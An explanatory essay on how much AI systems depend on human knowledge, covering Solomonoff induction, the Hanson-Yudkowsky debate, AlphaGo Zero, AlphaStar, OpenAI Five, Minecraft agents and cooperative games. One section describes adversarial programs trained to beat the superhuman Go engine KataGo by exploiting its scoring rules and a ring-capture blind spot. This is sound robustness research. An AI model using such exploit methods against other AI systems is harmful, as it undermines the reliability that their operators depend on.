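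titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, examined the claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Newton's theory implies that two falling apples attract each other. But for apples of 100 grams each, half a metre apart, the force is a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. titotal calculates that this attraction would move them about the width of a hydrogen atom in ten seconds. The correct figure is roughly ten times that, but a webcam would have no chance of detecting either.

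The camera shows two apples falling side by side without approaching each other, which looks like evidence against mutual attraction. To explain the fall by gravity, the learner has to imagine an object out of view that is about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. It would be simpler to suppose that the room is inside an accelerating spaceship, or that the ground pulls on everything equally. Physicists needed experiments designed to choose between these ideas. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two objects with a 160-kilogram ball and a delicate balance, enclosed to keep out the wind. The evidence for relativity over Newton's theory came from a slight drift in Mercury's orbit and from photographs of starlight bending around the Sun during an eclipse.

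More frames would not necessarily help, because frame 2,001 of a falling apple adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. titotal also reveals that the two pictures in the post, an apple and some grass, are computer graphics. The software that made them contains neither theory of gravity.

Some readers disagreed, and one argued that relativity might be about as simple as Newton's theory, because simplicity depends on the length of the equations rather than the difficulty of calculating with them. titotal conceded that relativity could be simpler for someone who knew what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, but three frames of an apple don't contain that knowledge.

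Another reader pointed out that an ideal learner has to explain the pixels as well as the physics. Its program must describe a camera, a planet and an apple, which takes far more bits than the laws of gravity. The learner might even choose strange physics if that made the rest of the program shorter. A third reader thought all this would fit into a few megabytes, so a gigabyte of video might be enough. Nobody in the discussion could check these numbers, which matter because the error ceiling is only informative when the amount of data is large compared with *K*.

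Taken literally, Yudkowsky's claim is almost trivial, because Solomonoff's learner gives relativity some probability before it has seen any data. titotal gives good reasons to doubt the stronger claim that relativity would rank near the top. If relativity takes 20 more bits to write down than a rival and both fit the frames equally well, the odds against it stay at about a million to one, however many frames the learner sees. To rank near the top, relativity would have to be about as short as its best rivals, and nobody has shown that it is. These objections don't refute Yudkowsky's broader point that people could learn far more from their data than they do, but that point doesn't establish how close a real machine could get to the limit.

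### Knowledge also saves search

Solomonoff's ceiling applies to errors of prediction and ignores the computing power and trial and error it takes to find the answer. Consider a lock with a ten-digit code. There are 10 billion possible codes, so someone could tell you the right one in about 33 bits, which is less than this sentence contains. How long it takes to open the lock without being told depends on what you learn from each try:

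| What each try reveals | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| Whether the whole code is right | About 5 billion |
| Whether one particular digit is right | About 55 |

At one try a second, 5 billion tries take about 158 years and 55 take less than a minute. The 55 comes from finding the ten digits one at a time, where each digit takes between one and ten tries, or 5.5 on average.

A better algorithm helps a lot if the lock clicks whenever a digit is right. A learner that used the clicks would need 55 tries, while one that ignored them might need billions. If nothing happens until the whole code is right, a better algorithm hardly helps. The best strategy is never to try the same code twice, which takes about 5 billion tries on average, compared with 10 billion for guessing at random and forgetting every guess.

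Search can take too long even when the learner has all the information it needs. Suppose the maker stamps a scrambled version of the code on the lock, using a formula that nobody knows how to reverse. Solomonoff's learner could work out the code immediately, because it has unlimited computing power. A real computer would have to scramble one candidate after another until one matched the stamp. At a billion candidates a second, a ten-digit code would take about 5 seconds on average, but a twenty-digit code would take about 1,600 years. Someone who already knew the longer code could pass it on in only about 66 bits.

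People can improve some techniques one part at a time because they soon see whether each change helped. A hunter, for example, can tell fairly quickly whether a new harpoon head holds better than the old one. A fast learner might work out the Inuit harpoon this way in far less time than the Inuit took. Detoxifying manioc is harder to learn by trial and error because mistakes take so long to show. It is hard to say how much human knowledge has such slow feedback, but the more there is, the more an AI would gain from being told what people already know.

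Human experts also depend on feedback. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reproduces the psychologist James Shanteau's 1992 list of professions whose experts perform well or badly. Chess masters, test pilots and weather forecasters perform well, while parole officers, stock brokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts perform badly. Weather forecasters do the same task repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right, but intelligence analysts may never find out. A machine in the analysts' position would have the same problem, however good its algorithm.

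### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

The No Free Lunch theorem that Marcus cites is one of a family of results showing, roughly, that no learner beats any other on average across all possible problems, counted equally. Suppose you have seen the bits 111 and want to predict the next one. If every four-bit string is equally likely, 1110 is exactly as probable as 1111, so the first three bits don't help you predict the fourth. Similarly, if all codes for the silent lock are equally likely, every strategy that avoids repeats takes the same average number of tries.

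Sterkenburg concludes that every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, which help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others. Even Solomonoff's learner assumes that a program generates the data, and it favours shorter programs. If you knew that the lock's owner liked to use old phone numbers as codes, you could expect to need far fewer than 5 billion tries. But trying phone numbers first would take more tries than average on locks whose owners avoided them.

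The theorems don't imply that all learners are equally good in our world, because the real world has plenty of patterns, while almost all the strings the theorems average over are noise. They also don't support the claim that AI needs human cultural knowledge, since a learner's assumptions can come from elsewhere. Animals got theirs from evolution, and a general preference for simplicity can be written down in a line or two.

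### What no algorithm can remove

Some facts are accidents of history, and a learner can't deduce them from anything more basic. Nothing in physics determines that "dog" is the English word for a dog. If an AI had a list of 50,000 words and a separate list of their 50,000 meanings, and the pairing were completely arbitrary, it would need about 700,000 bits of information to match them up. Real languages are somewhat more regular, since "doghouse" is easy to guess from "dog" and "house", but the AI would still have to learn most of the basic words individually. A country's laws are similar. An AI needs only one bit to learn which side of the road a country drives on, but it has to get that bit from data.

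As Yudkowsky himself says, a learner can't find out anything about a quantity from an observation that isn't correlated with it. Film of a falling apple won't reveal English vocabulary. An AI could learn many such facts by watching people instead of reading what they wrote, so this limit doesn't make text essential. But the information has to come from people or from traces they have left. In Solomonoff's terms, these facts are part of *K*, and 700,000 extra bits would raise the error ceiling by about 240,000.

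Experiments also take time. Doctors who want to know whether patients survive for five years after a treatment have to wait five years. A better learner could choose more informative experiments, run many at once and build more precise instruments, which can reveal a small effect sooner. titotal expects that an AI given the same observations would have worked out the laws of physics much faster than people did, but would still have needed the experiments. An AI with records of finished experiments would not have to wait for their results.

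In chaotic systems, tiny differences grow until they make a forecast useless. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Each tenfold improvement in the accuracy of the measurements would then extend the useful forecast by a little less than a week. Solomonoff's result doesn't remove this limit, because it concerns how closely the learner's predictions match the true probabilities. After enough flips of a fair coin, an ideal learner assigns heads a probability of about 50%, but it still guesses wrong half the time.

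The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence argues that this kind of uncertainty limits how useful intelligence can be. Sotala accepts that the limit is real but doubts that people are close to it. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournament, the best amateurs predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. An AI might be able to forecast even further ahead before chaos made its predictions unreliable.

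Past events are often as hard to calculate as future ones. An AI that knew all of physics couldn't work out who won a particular election in 1948, but it could look up the answer if somebody had written it down.

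## What did AlphaGo Zero show?

The theory of ideal learners doesn't settle how much a real program could do without human records. Yudkowsky argued about this with the economist Robin Hanson from 2008 to 2011, first on their shared blog and then in a live debate at a trading firm. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript. Their main subject was whether one AI could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. Much of the argument depended on whether a mind's ability comes mostly from its *architecture* (its general design and learning algorithm) or from its *content* (everything it knows).

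Hanson thought content mattered most. His *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) predicts that future superintelligences will owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources". He pointed to research on innovation, which finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements, and he saw no reason for intelligence to be different. He also cited Doug Lenat, who wrote an early AI program that Yudkowsky admired. Lenat had concluded that AI was short of knowledge rather than good designs. In the live debate, Hanson imagined giving some people better brains and leaving them in a forest. He expected everyone else to outcompete them by using the knowledge that humans have built up since they first had language.

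Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees have had millions of years to accumulate useful habits, yet humans overtook them at almost everything. He said that "anyone who doesn't have the architecture isn't really in the running". Growing up among people doesn't close the gap. He gave the example of Kanzi, an ape who picked up human skills as an infant by watching researchers try to teach his mother, but who never became a scientist. Hanson agreed that something had changed in human brains, but he thought it was the ability to pass on culture, and he doubted that many more changes of that size remained to be found.

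Neither man took the extreme position. Yudkowsky expected the first powerful AI to take "a lot of information off the Internet". He was defending an architecture that could absorb content quickly, which is compatible with the head-start claim. Hanson accepted that a box the size of a brain could be vastly more powerful than a brain. But if the improvement consisted of a million small pieces, he would call most of it content even if Yudkowsky called it architecture. This makes it hard to say what evidence would have proved either man wrong.

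### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, first learned to predict human experts' moves. AlphaGo Zero started with random play instead and improved through the same cycle of search, self-play and training as AlphaZero. Its network gives each possible move a probability *p* and forecasts the result as a number *v*, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Training brings *p* closer to the search's choices and *v* closer to the actual results.

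In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report that the program runs 1,600 simulations before each move. Each simulation follows promising moves until it reaches a new position. The network evaluates that position, and the program updates its estimates of the moves that led there. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program picks each move with a probability equal to that move's share of the simulations. After that, it always plays the move that the simulations tried most often. A newly trained network replaces the best one so far only if it wins more than 55% of 400 games against it. The winner then generates the next games, in batches of 25,000.

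The loop works because the search usually chooses better moves than the network does by itself. Each simulation picks the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *Q* is the average forecast so far after the move, *P* is the network's original probability for the move, *N* is the number of simulations so far, and *n* is how many of them tried the move. The constant *c* controls how much the program explores.

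Suppose there are only two sensible moves, and the network gives A a probability of 80% and B 20%. After 100 simulations, the search has tried A 80 times, with an average forecast of 0.1, and B 20 times, with an average forecast of 0.2. If *c* is 1, A scores about 0.20 and B about 0.30, so the next simulation tries B. If the averages stayed the same, B would end up with about 1,300 of the 1,600 simulations, or 81%. Early in a game, training would therefore push the network's probability for B from 20% towards 81%.

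More precisely, training reduces the quantity

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + λ‖θ‖²

where *z* is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, π (pi) is the search's probability for each move, and the sum covers all the moves. The last term discourages extreme values of the network's settings, θ (theta), and the constant λ (lambda) determines how strongly.

A game of Go can last 200 moves, and the result only shows who won. AlphaGo Zero's search gives the network something to learn from at every move. This feedback is unreliable at first, because an untrained network's forecasts are useless. The forecasts improve because the network also learns from the results of finished games, which the rules always score correctly.

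### What the matches measured

AlphaGo Zero's first training run took about three days and 4.9 million games. The program overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and beat it 100–0 after 72 hours. A second run, with a network twice as deep, took 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. It used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but had started with human games.

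Silver and colleagues also compared the programs on a rating scale where a player who is 200 points ahead should win about 75% of the time:

| Program | Human help with how to play | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Expert games, hand-designed inputs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Expert games to start with, hand-designed inputs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | None | 5,185 |
| The same AlphaGo Zero network without search | None | 3,055 |

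AlphaGo Zero still depended heavily on the search routine that DeepMind's programmers wrote. Without it, the rating falls by more than 2,000 points, as the last row shows.

The 100–0 score doesn't isolate the effect of the human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network than AlphaGo Lee. To measure the network's effect, Silver and colleagues trained four designs on the same self-play games. A more modern network added over 600 points, and using one network for both moves and forecasts added about 600 more. The 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 points ahead of AlphaGo Lee, so better design might explain most of the gap. This supports Yudkowsky's view that architecture matters, but it is weaker evidence that human games limited the program. The match against Master is a fairer comparison, though Master also had hand-designed inputs and a different way of evaluating positions.

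In another experiment, a network of the same design learned to copy expert moves from KGS, an online Go server. It predicted about 60% of the experts' moves, and at first it played better than the self-taught program. The self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours, although the copier was still better at predicting human moves.

This experiment compares self-play with pure imitation, so it doesn't directly test the head-start claim. A direct test would give the copier the same self-play training and measure how long its advantage lasted. But the self-taught program reached the copier's level within a day, so the head start from human games in Go was probably no more than about a day of training.

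AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people knew about Go. After three hours of training, it played like a beginner, trying greedily to capture stones. By 19 hours, it had learned the basics of which groups of stones can survive and how to control territory. It found corner sequences that professionals use, and later more often played variations that nobody had known about.

AlphaGo Zero was surprisingly slow to learn ladders, in which one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board. Ladders are among the first things people learn about Go. A beginner who has seen a few steps can usually work out the rest, but the network apparently had more difficulty generalising the pattern.

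Later DeepMind programs relied on less human input. AlphaGo Zero had used the symmetry of the Go board, but AlphaZero did not. MuZero also stopped using the rules in its search and instead learned to predict the consequences of its moves. However, it still practised in an environment that enforced the rules and determined who had won.

### Millions of games

Like AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero replaced human data with far more data it generated itself. In three days it played over 50 times as many games as a person would play in fifty years at five a day, and in its 40-day run it played about 320 times as many.

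A professional also learns from teachers, books and other people's games, so it might be fairer to compare AlphaGo Zero with everyone who has ever played. Silver and colleagues say that humankind built up its knowledge of Go from millions of games over thousands of years. By that standard, AlphaGo Zero doesn't look so wasteful. But it had to rediscover that knowledge, much of which a student can learn from a book.

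AlphaGo Zero also needed a lot of computing power to train. If a game lasts 200 moves and each search takes 0.4 seconds, playing 4.9 million games one at a time would take about 12 years. To finish in three days, DeepMind would have needed to run about 1,500 searches at once. Once trained, AlphaGo Zero needed only a single machine with four of Google's AI chips to play its matches.

Some human knowledge may still make learning more efficient, even in Go. KataGo, a strong self-taught program, has inputs that include a hand-designed marker for stones that could be captured in a ladder. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that KataGo's improvements made it several orders of magnitude more efficient than earlier programs such as ELF OpenGo. Those improvements also include a better network and better training methods, so we can't tell how much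 of the gain came from the hand-designed inputs.

### The debate resumes

In 2017 Yudkowsky claimed AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate. He did so in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. He argued that people had spent centuries developing knowledge of Go and teaching it to children, and a program that ignored all of it had played better. He summed up his earlier position as "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap", and thought the result had confirmed it.

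He also emphasised how simple the program was. AlphaGo Zero had fewer parts than earlier versions of AlphaGo and no hand-designed features, and a single laboratory had built it. As he understood Hanson's view, applying AI to a new field should instead require many specialised components from many different companies.

Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can teach itself. He suggested Hanson might now argue that the real world contains many facts that are hard to learn, however fast an AI can think. He regarded this as a new assumption and wanted people to watch for evidence against it.

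Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool. Computer science already had many of these, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and they do their jobs much better than any person could. But most useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, and the hard part is managing that complexity. He had never denied that people would find more simple tools, but he doubted that a few of them would be enough for an AI that could do everything people do, so AlphaGo Zero didn't change his mind much.

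This was consistent with what he had said before. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, reports that he compares intelligence to living things and industrial economies, which develop through many small improvements. But his reply makes his position difficult to test, because he can always count the next success as one more tool. One commenter objected that AlphaGo Zero had replaced most of a complicated system, rather than just adding a tool to it, and played better. Another suggested that Yudkowsky's view would look stronger if AI systems kept becoming more capable for a long time without becoming more complicated.

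A 2023 review on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, covered the whole debate and judged, for each disagreement, whether Yudkowsky's or Hanson's views would have left a reader more surprised by what happened later. It favored Yudkowsky on Cyc, Lenat's project to give an AI common sense by entering facts by hand, which Hanson had thought was promising. It favored Hanson on the importance of computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that an ordinary desktop computer from 2008 could run a mind about as intelligent as a human, but most progress since 2012 had relied on much bigger computers.

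The reviewer found it harder to say who was right about human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero supported Yudkowsky, but GPT-4, which the reviewer considered much more general than any game-playing program, had learned from a large share of everything people have written. The reviewer also claimed, more doubtfully, that programs for the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 had needed human data to get started. The reviewer put Hanson slightly ahead if language models were a better guide to future AI than AlphaGo Zero, but considered that uncertain and thought neither man's predictions were clear enough for him to claim victory.

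One reader of the review would have declared Hanson the clear winner on this question, because the most useful AI systems mostly imitated people and game-playing programs were the exception. Another thought the review was too kind to him. To this reader, Hanson's enthusiasm for Cyc suggested that he expected engineers to build in each skill and piece of knowledge separately, and so would have been surprised that one large network could learn so much from ordinary text. A third complained that language models were overhyped and proved nothing about general intelligence.

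Hanson and Yudkowsky were both partly right about language models. The models need an enormous amount of human content, as Hanson's view suggests, but they acquire it with a general learning algorithm rather than through years of hand-coding. This is closer to the AI Yudkowsky described in 2011, which would read the internet, than to his later dismissal of everything people have learned. Language models therefore give little support to the claim that AI could bypass human knowledge, even if they count in favour of simple architectures.

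### What carries over from Go

Go has a clear winner and no hidden information. Another advantage is that its rules contain all the information needed to play it perfectly. A computer with unlimited power could work out the best move in any position without ever seeing a game. Human knowledge of Go is useful because it saves people from doing that search.

A lot of other human knowledge, such as English vocabulary, isn't in any set of rules, so a program couldn't recover it by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero's success is therefore good evidence that a machine can replace the results of human thinking when it can redo that thinking. It is much weaker evidence that a machine could replace the results of human observation. So the "new assumption" Yudkowsky wanted people to watch is better supported than he suggests.

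Self-play also provides an opponent of the right strength. At first, both sides play terribly, so even a slight improvement leads to more wins. As the program gets better, so does its opponent. Franklin's men had no easier Arctic to practise in. Researchers can sometimes create easier versions of a real task, but someone has to design them and make sure the skills learned there still work in the real world.

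In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar techniques would help with protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials. DeepMind's AlphaFold later made great progress in predicting the shapes of proteins, but it learned from shapes that biologists had worked out by experiment, information that self-play could not provide.

Even in Go, the programmers had to choose a precise definition of winning. When people finish a game, they usually agree on which stones are dead, meaning the stones could not avoid capture if play continued. A program playing at random may stop long before this is clear. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained with Tromp-Taylor rules, which can score any position automatically, although its matches used Chinese rules. This difference between what people mean by winning and what a program can check also mattered for KataGo.

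### Weaknesses that self-play missed

Wang and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo. It started with random play and learned from games against fixed versions of KataGo, beginning with weaker ones. It could consult KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It had no other advantage and could only make legal moves.

Their first attacker exploited the scoring rules. It secured one corner and scattered a few stones through areas that KataGo controlled. When KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, which ended the game. A human player would have considered the scattered stones dead, but under Tromp-Taylor rules they prevented KataGo from scoring those areas. The attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, and its training used only 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's.

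The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a new attacker, which found a more serious weakness. The attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won over 97% of its games this way when KataGo used enough search to play at a superhuman level. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move, the attacker won 72% of the time. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

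Wang and colleagues found that even amateurs could beat the attackers at Go. But human experts learned to use the ring strategy without a computer's help and consistently beat several superhuman programs with it. So AlphaGo Zero's successors can be far better than any human in normal play and still make mistakes that a good amateur would avoid.

One likely reason is that a self-taught program trains only on positions that arise when it plays itself. If the ring strategy is bad against most opponents, the program will rarely try it and won't learn how to respond. In theory, some idealised forms of self-play reach a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training did not, despite millions of games.

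Wang and colleagues' result weakens the claim that self-play had taught these programs everything people know about Go. KataGo had failed to learn, in a general form, something amateurs understand about when a group of stones is in danger. But this doesn't show that KataGo needed human games. Image-recognition systems that learn from human labels have similar weaknesses, and the attacking programs discovered KataGo's weakness without copying anyone.

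KataGo's developer tried to fix the problem by adding positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the December 2023 version of KataGo and found that a retrained attacker won 65% of its games. In February 2024 the developer added positions from the new attacks, but another attacker still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo was examining 65,536 positions per move. The lower win rates suggest that the extra training helped. However, the latest attacker had only changed the size and shape of the ring, which a human player could have dealt with easily.

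## Does learning without human examples work outside board games?

In Go, both players see the whole board, and a game ends after a few hundred moves. The video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 are much harder. Players see only what is near their own units, act in real time and make thousands of decisions in a game. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league in StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five, built by OpenAI, beat the world champions at Dota 2. Only AlphaStar needed human games to get started.

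### AlphaStar and the problem of exploration

AlphaStar chooses from about 10^26 possible actions at each step, according to Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They explain why such a game is hard to learn by trial and error. Suppose a program has learned to fight with ground units, but aircraft would be better. To discover this by chance, it would have to construct the right buildings, produce the aircraft and fly them well, which takes thousands of steps. Until it can do all of that, moving towards aircraft makes it lose more often, so training pushes it back to ground units.

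DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to predict the actions of players in the top 22%, using 971,000 recorded games. This alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. AlphaStar then spent 44 days on reinforcement learning in a league of programs, some of which trained only to find weaknesses in the others. The final version ranked above 99.8% of players.

The human games still influenced AlphaStar during those 44 days. It paid a penalty whenever its choices drifted away from those of the program that imitated people. In some games, it also earned a reward for building things in the order a particular human player had. Vinyals and colleagues tested the effect of each use of human data in a smaller experiment, with one map and one match-up:

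| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

The program trained without human games scored lower than the game's own "very easy" computer opponent, which scored 418. Reinforcement learning added only 84 points to imitation when the program was free to move away from human play, and much more when it had to stay close to it. So the human games gave AlphaStar a good starting point and also kept it practising strategies it might otherwise have abandoned.

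This is still weak evidence for the necessity claim. The reinforcement learning runs stopped after 10 billion steps, and the program without human games was told only whether it had won, lost or drawn. It might have done better with a longer run or with more frequent rewards, which OpenAI used for Dota 2.

### OpenAI Five and hand-made rewards

OpenAI Five learned by self-play and never learned to imitate human players. It played one game in five against an older version of itself. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports only one use of data from human games. During training, the system randomly varied the items each character bought, drawing the new ones from records of what people usually buy.

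But people helped it in other ways. Team members who knew the game wrote a list of rewards at the start of the project. The program earned 5 points for winning and 0.006 for each unit of gold. It lost 1 point when a character died and 0.15 for every second a character spent in the wrong part of the map. People also wrote rules for choosing which items to buy and which abilities to improve, and for running the courier that delivers items. The game was also simpler than usual, with 17 of the 117 characters available.

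Berner and colleagues tested how much the extra rewards mattered by training a small version of the program that was rewarded only for winning. It learned much more slowly, but it reached a rating of 155, compared with about 105 for a hand-coded program that could beat beginners. The version that beat the world champions was rated 254. On this scale, a player who is 8 points ahead should win about 80% of the time, so the small version was still far below professional level when the experiment ended. The experiment shows that the program could get past the beginner stage without the extra rewards, but not that it could have become a champion.

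In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, including the many games that people abandoned. By then it had trained for 180 days, learning from about a million frames every second, or well over 10,000 years of play in total.

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five therefore got human knowledge in different ways. DeepMind trained AlphaStar on examples of good play, while OpenAI gave its program a list of things good players try to achieve. The list requires far less human data, but someone has to understand the game well enough to write it.

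### Three ways to find a diamond

Minecraft allows a better comparison of these approaches because researchers have tried several of them on roughly the same task, getting a diamond. The player starts with nothing in a randomly generated world of blocks and has to chop wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a better one, and then find and smelt iron for a pickaxe that can dig out diamonds. This takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

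**Learning from videos.** In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) used online videos of people playing Minecraft to train a program to play it. The videos don't show which keys the players pressed, so the researchers trained a network on a small amount of play with recorded key presses and used it to guess the key presses in the videos. The program learned to imitate the players, then improved through reinforcement learning until it could craft diamond tools. The researchers described tasks this hard as "impossible to learn from scratch via reinforcement learning".

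**Learning from its own play.** Seven months later, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, reported that their program DreamerV3 had collected diamonds without any human examples. It has three parts that learn together:

1. The *world model* predicts what will happen after each possible action, including any reward.
2. The *critic* estimates how much reward will follow from a situation.
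3. The *actor* chooses actions, and learns from imagined sequences of 16 steps that the world model generates.

Because the actor trains on imagined experience, it can learn from the same piece of real experience many times. Every DreamerV3 agent the researchers trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. Each agent needed one graphics chip for nine days, while the final VPT agent needed 720 chips for the same length of time.

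DreamerV3's result undermines the claim that human examples were necessary, but its task was easier than VPT's. It had to find a diamond but didn't have to make tools from it, and it used simpler controls. The researchers also made blocks easier to break, because a program that picks its actions partly at random struggles to hold down a key.

DreamerV3 also received a reward for each of 12 items on the way to a diamond. Like the clicks in the lock example, each reward marks one more correct step. Whoever chose those 12 items had to know the steps. The experiment doesn't show whether DreamerV3 could have found a diamond if only the diamond had earned a reward.

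In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid contractors, including their key presses, without letting it practise in the real game. Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the video, then to imitate the players and predict rewards. Finally, it practised inside its own world model and improved on the play it had copied.

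| Program | Experience | Other help from people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, imitation only | 270,000 hours of online video | Recorded key presses for a small amount of play | Made sticks in 53% of hour-long games, no diamonds |
| DreamerV3 | About 1,400 hours of its own play | Rewards for 12 items, simpler controls, easier block breaking | Every trained agent found at least one diamond |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours of recorded human play | Labels for 20 tasks, a list of goals in order | Diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long games |

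Dreamer 4 succeeded in only 0.7% of games, or about seven diamonds in 1,000 games. It did better at the earlier steps, making an iron pickaxe in 29% of games. Hafner and colleagues also trained Gemma 3, a Google model that had already learned from a large amount of text and images, to imitate the contractors. It made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. This was better than imitation from scratch, so general knowledge helped, but learning to predict Minecraft helped more.

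The world model learned most of what it needed from the video alone. When the researchers removed the key presses from all but 100 hours of the recordings, the model kept at least 85% of the accuracy it gained from having all of them. This test measured how well the model predicted the effects of actions, not how many diamonds it found. The videos also still showed people who knew how to play, and thousands of hours of random wandering would contain very little about how to get or use an iron pickaxe.

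Human recordings did not greatly reduce the amount of experience needed in Minecraft. Dreamer 4 learned from more hours of human play than DreamerV3 spent playing the game itself, although Dreamer 4's task was harder. The advantage of recordings is that a program can learn from them without making its early mistakes in the real world. This matters a lot for a robot but hardly at all in Minecraft, where dying does no real harm.

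### Playing with people

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program that finds a strategy no opponent can exploit doesn't need to know how people play. This changes when players need to cooperate, because a good choice then depends on what the others expect.

Hengyuan Hu and colleagues at Facebook gave a simple example of this problem in 2020. Two players each choose one of ten levers without talking, and they get paid only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1, and the tenth pays 0.9. A program that trains with a copy of itself will settle on one of the nine and always get 1. But if two such programs train separately and then meet, they will probably have settled on different levers, so their average payment is only about 0.11. They would get 0.9 if they both chose the tenth lever, which is the only one that stands out.

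Hu and colleagues found the same problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players can see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Good teams develop conventions, such as treating a hint about a card as a request to play it. A program trained by self-play scored about 24 out of 25 with itself, but only about 2.5 with programs that had learned separately by the same method. With human partners it scored about 9.

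The researchers then changed the training so that each partner saw the card colours shuffled differently. This prevented the partners from inventing arbitrary codes, such as using red to mean "play your first card". A program trained this way, without any human games, scored about 16 when playing with people. So a better algorithm can avoid some conventions that would confuse a stranger, though it can't learn which conventions the stranger uses.

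Diplomacy combines cooperation with competition. Seven players each control a European power and write down their moves in secret. In 2021 another Facebook team trained a program called DORA from scratch on a version without negotiation. It was superhuman when only two powers were in play. In the seven-player game, a single DORA playing against six copies of a strong program that had learned from human games got less than one-seventh of the score. A single copy of the human-trained program did even worse against six DORAs. Each program had apparently learned a way of playing that worked well with its own copies but badly with outsiders.

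The team's next program, Diplodocus, combined self-play with a model of how people play. It looks for moves that score well without straying too far from human habits. If *Q* is the expected score of a move and τ (tau) is the probability that a person would choose it, the program chooses the move with a probability proportional to

τ × e^(*Q*/λ)

where λ (lambda) controls how closely it follows people. Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, but B has an expected score of 0.3 and A only 0.2. If λ is 0.1, the program chooses B about 23% of the time. If λ is 0.01, it chooses B almost always. AlphaStar's penalty for drifting from human play works in a similar way, but its main purpose was to help the program explore. In Diplodocus, it helps the program predict and fit in with the people at the table.

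In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus each had a higher average score than any person who played more than two games. This is good evidence that human data can help even a very strong program when its success depends on other people. DORA failed to fit in, but it may still have played very well against copies of itself.

In the ordinary version of Diplomacy, players also talk to each other. Programs that practise only with each other might invent their own language, but human players wouldn't understand it. Cicero, which Meta (formerly Facebook) built for this version in 2022, learned to negotiate from the messages in human games.

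### Robots can't play for 10,000 years

OpenAI Five could gather so much experience because its games ran in parallel on thousands of computers. A thousand robots working day and night would need more than ten years to gather as much. They would also break things, and someone would have to put everything back after each attempt.

Some robot skills don't take nearly that long. In 2022 a team that included Danijar Hafner used an earlier version of Dreamer to teach a four-legged robot to walk in about an hour, without a simulator or demonstrations. But a robot learning to walk gets useful feedback almost constantly, because it can measure whether it is upright and moving forward. It is much harder to write a reward for folding a shirt, and random arm movements will almost never fold one.

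Developers therefore usually begin with demonstrations. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, released a model called π\*0.6 in November 2025 that learns tasks such as folding laundry and making espresso. It starts by imitating people who steer the robot by remote control. It then practises the tasks, with people taking over to correct its mistakes, and learns from both the corrections and its own attempts. On some of the hardest tasks, this second stage more than doubled the number it could finish in an hour and roughly halved its failures. The model clearly benefited from its own experience, but people were involved in both stages.

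Robots can need less real practice if they practise in a learned simulator, as Dreamer 4 does in Minecraft. Hafner and colleagues trained the same kind of world model on recordings of robots. People could then steer a simulated robot to pick up objects or turn over a bowl, and the results looked realistic. This test did not include a robot that had learned from the simulator.

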